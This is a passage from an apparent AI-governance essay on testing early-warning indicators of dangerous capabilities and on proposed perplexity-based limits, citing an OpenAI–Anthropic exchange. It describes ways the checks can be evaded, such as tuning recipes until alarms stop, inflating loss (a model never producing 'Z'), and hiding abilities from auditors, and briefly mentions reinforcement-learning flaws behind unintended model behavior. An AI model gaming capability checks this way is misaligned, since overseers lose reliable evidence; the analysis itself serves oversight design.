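The previous calculations assume that the indicator's hit rate is fixed, but it could change once an alarm can stop a run, because the training team then benefits when the alarm doesn't go off. A team that abandons a recipe because of an alarm is using the indicator properly. If the team instead adjusts the recipe until the alarm stops, it may have removed the signal without removing the ability.

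Experiments on grokking have already separated indicators from the transitions they are meant to predict. Truong and colleagues blended networks' internal states to prevent the collapse in spectral entropy, and the networks still grokked. Networks also grokked when the researchers clamped the weight norm. The researchers were testing for causes, but a team trying to avoid a pause could suppress an indicator in the same way.

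Limits on computing have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the computing used to train the teacher. Policies that count only the student's training would miss most of the computing that produced the model.

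### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed this problem publicly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the essay's two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be hard to answer if developers could revise a limit as they approached it, which is also the reason to freeze an alarm rule.

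The essay refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity expresses the same information as the loss on text, and lower is better. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements, which show how quickly a forecast based on past models can fail. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed results for 13 models on a fixed set of held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and under five months at the later one. thezvi mentions a concern that the curve's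 shape is partly an artifact of measurement, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out dataset is small.

Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's curve in return, and raised three objections to using the measure as a limit. One is that it reflects only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan illustrated this with four OpenAI models:

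| Model | Loss | Combined capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. thezvi notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models improved a great deal.

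In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this gap for reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If that result applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov cautions that it may not apply, especially if a limit pushed companies to concentrate on other methods.

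According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan also objects to a limit on the first stage because he expects it to push companies to shift their effort toward reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each piece of text, so giving zero probability to a single Z in the text would make its perplexity infinite, and the model would appear to be far below any capability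 limit.

Auditors would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. The auditors might have to read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, they might disagree about what counts as cheating, since a company could have ordinary reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or what it trains the model to predict. A limit also lets companies accumulate better training methods that they don't use yet, which could cause a sudden jump if someone lifts or breaks the limit.

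Larsen and colleagues accept that one number is not enough, but they still favor a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party oversees it, because even a temporary delay is useful and the participants could improve the standard after each attempt to evade it. Kaplan also accepts that one number is not enough and would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

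Perplexity would fail the staged programme early. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary from overfeed.news, reports that Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast would be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify an ability or a test. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 also illustrates a fifth-stage failure, since a new training method broke the connection between the measurement and the ability.

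An indicator that might stop a training run also needs to be tested against deliberate evasion. The independent laboratory could ask a separate team to produce the ability without triggering the indicator, using any method a developer could plausibly use. The organizers should report these results separately. Even if the indicator caught 29 of 29 attempts, it might catch fewer than 90 percent of the next team's attempts, because that team could learn from the earlier failures. Developers could make evasion harder by letting auditors keep some of the indicators secret.

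### Can any trial cover an ability nobody has seen?

All seven stages rely on examples of the transition. There may be no examples for the abilities developers fear most, because no model has them yet. A skeptic can therefore accept every result from the trial and still object that the hidden runs came from the wrong population. Catching 29 transitions to copying is not reliable evidence about the first transition to an unprecedented hacking skill. Howe concedes much of this, since most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

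The best way to check whether indicators would work for new abilities is to test the method for building them instead of one finished indicator. An ability can be new to the people designing an indicator even if others have already seen it. Suppose one-billion-parameter models can do a certain task and 100-million-parameter models can't. The organizers would give a team the smaller models, a description of the task and the means to train more models up to that smaller size. The team would have to identify a likely component of the ability, build controls and freeze a rule before seeing any model that had the ability. The organizers would then score the rule on hidden runs at the larger size.

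Researchers could repeat the study with many abilities and different teams. If the method produced a reliable rule for 15 out of 20 abilities, its true success rate for abilities of that kind would probably be above 54 percent. The failures might also show that the method works for narrow skills with one critical component but fails for broad ones.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The organizers can only choose from abilities that some model already has, and the abilities people fear may be broader or may come from reinforcement learning. Reactor inspectors have a milder form of this problem. The flaws that engineers put into test pieces may be easier or harder to find than cracks that grow in service, and adding more test pieces of the same kind doesn't change that.

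This uncertainty matters more when a method raises no alarm than when it raises one. If the method had worked for most of the rehearsed abilities, an alarm for a new one would be a good reason to run more tests, and perhaps to pause. The absence of an alarm would be much weaker evidence, because the method might have missed the component that matters. A developer could therefore use alarms to add precautions well before it could use their absence to relax any.
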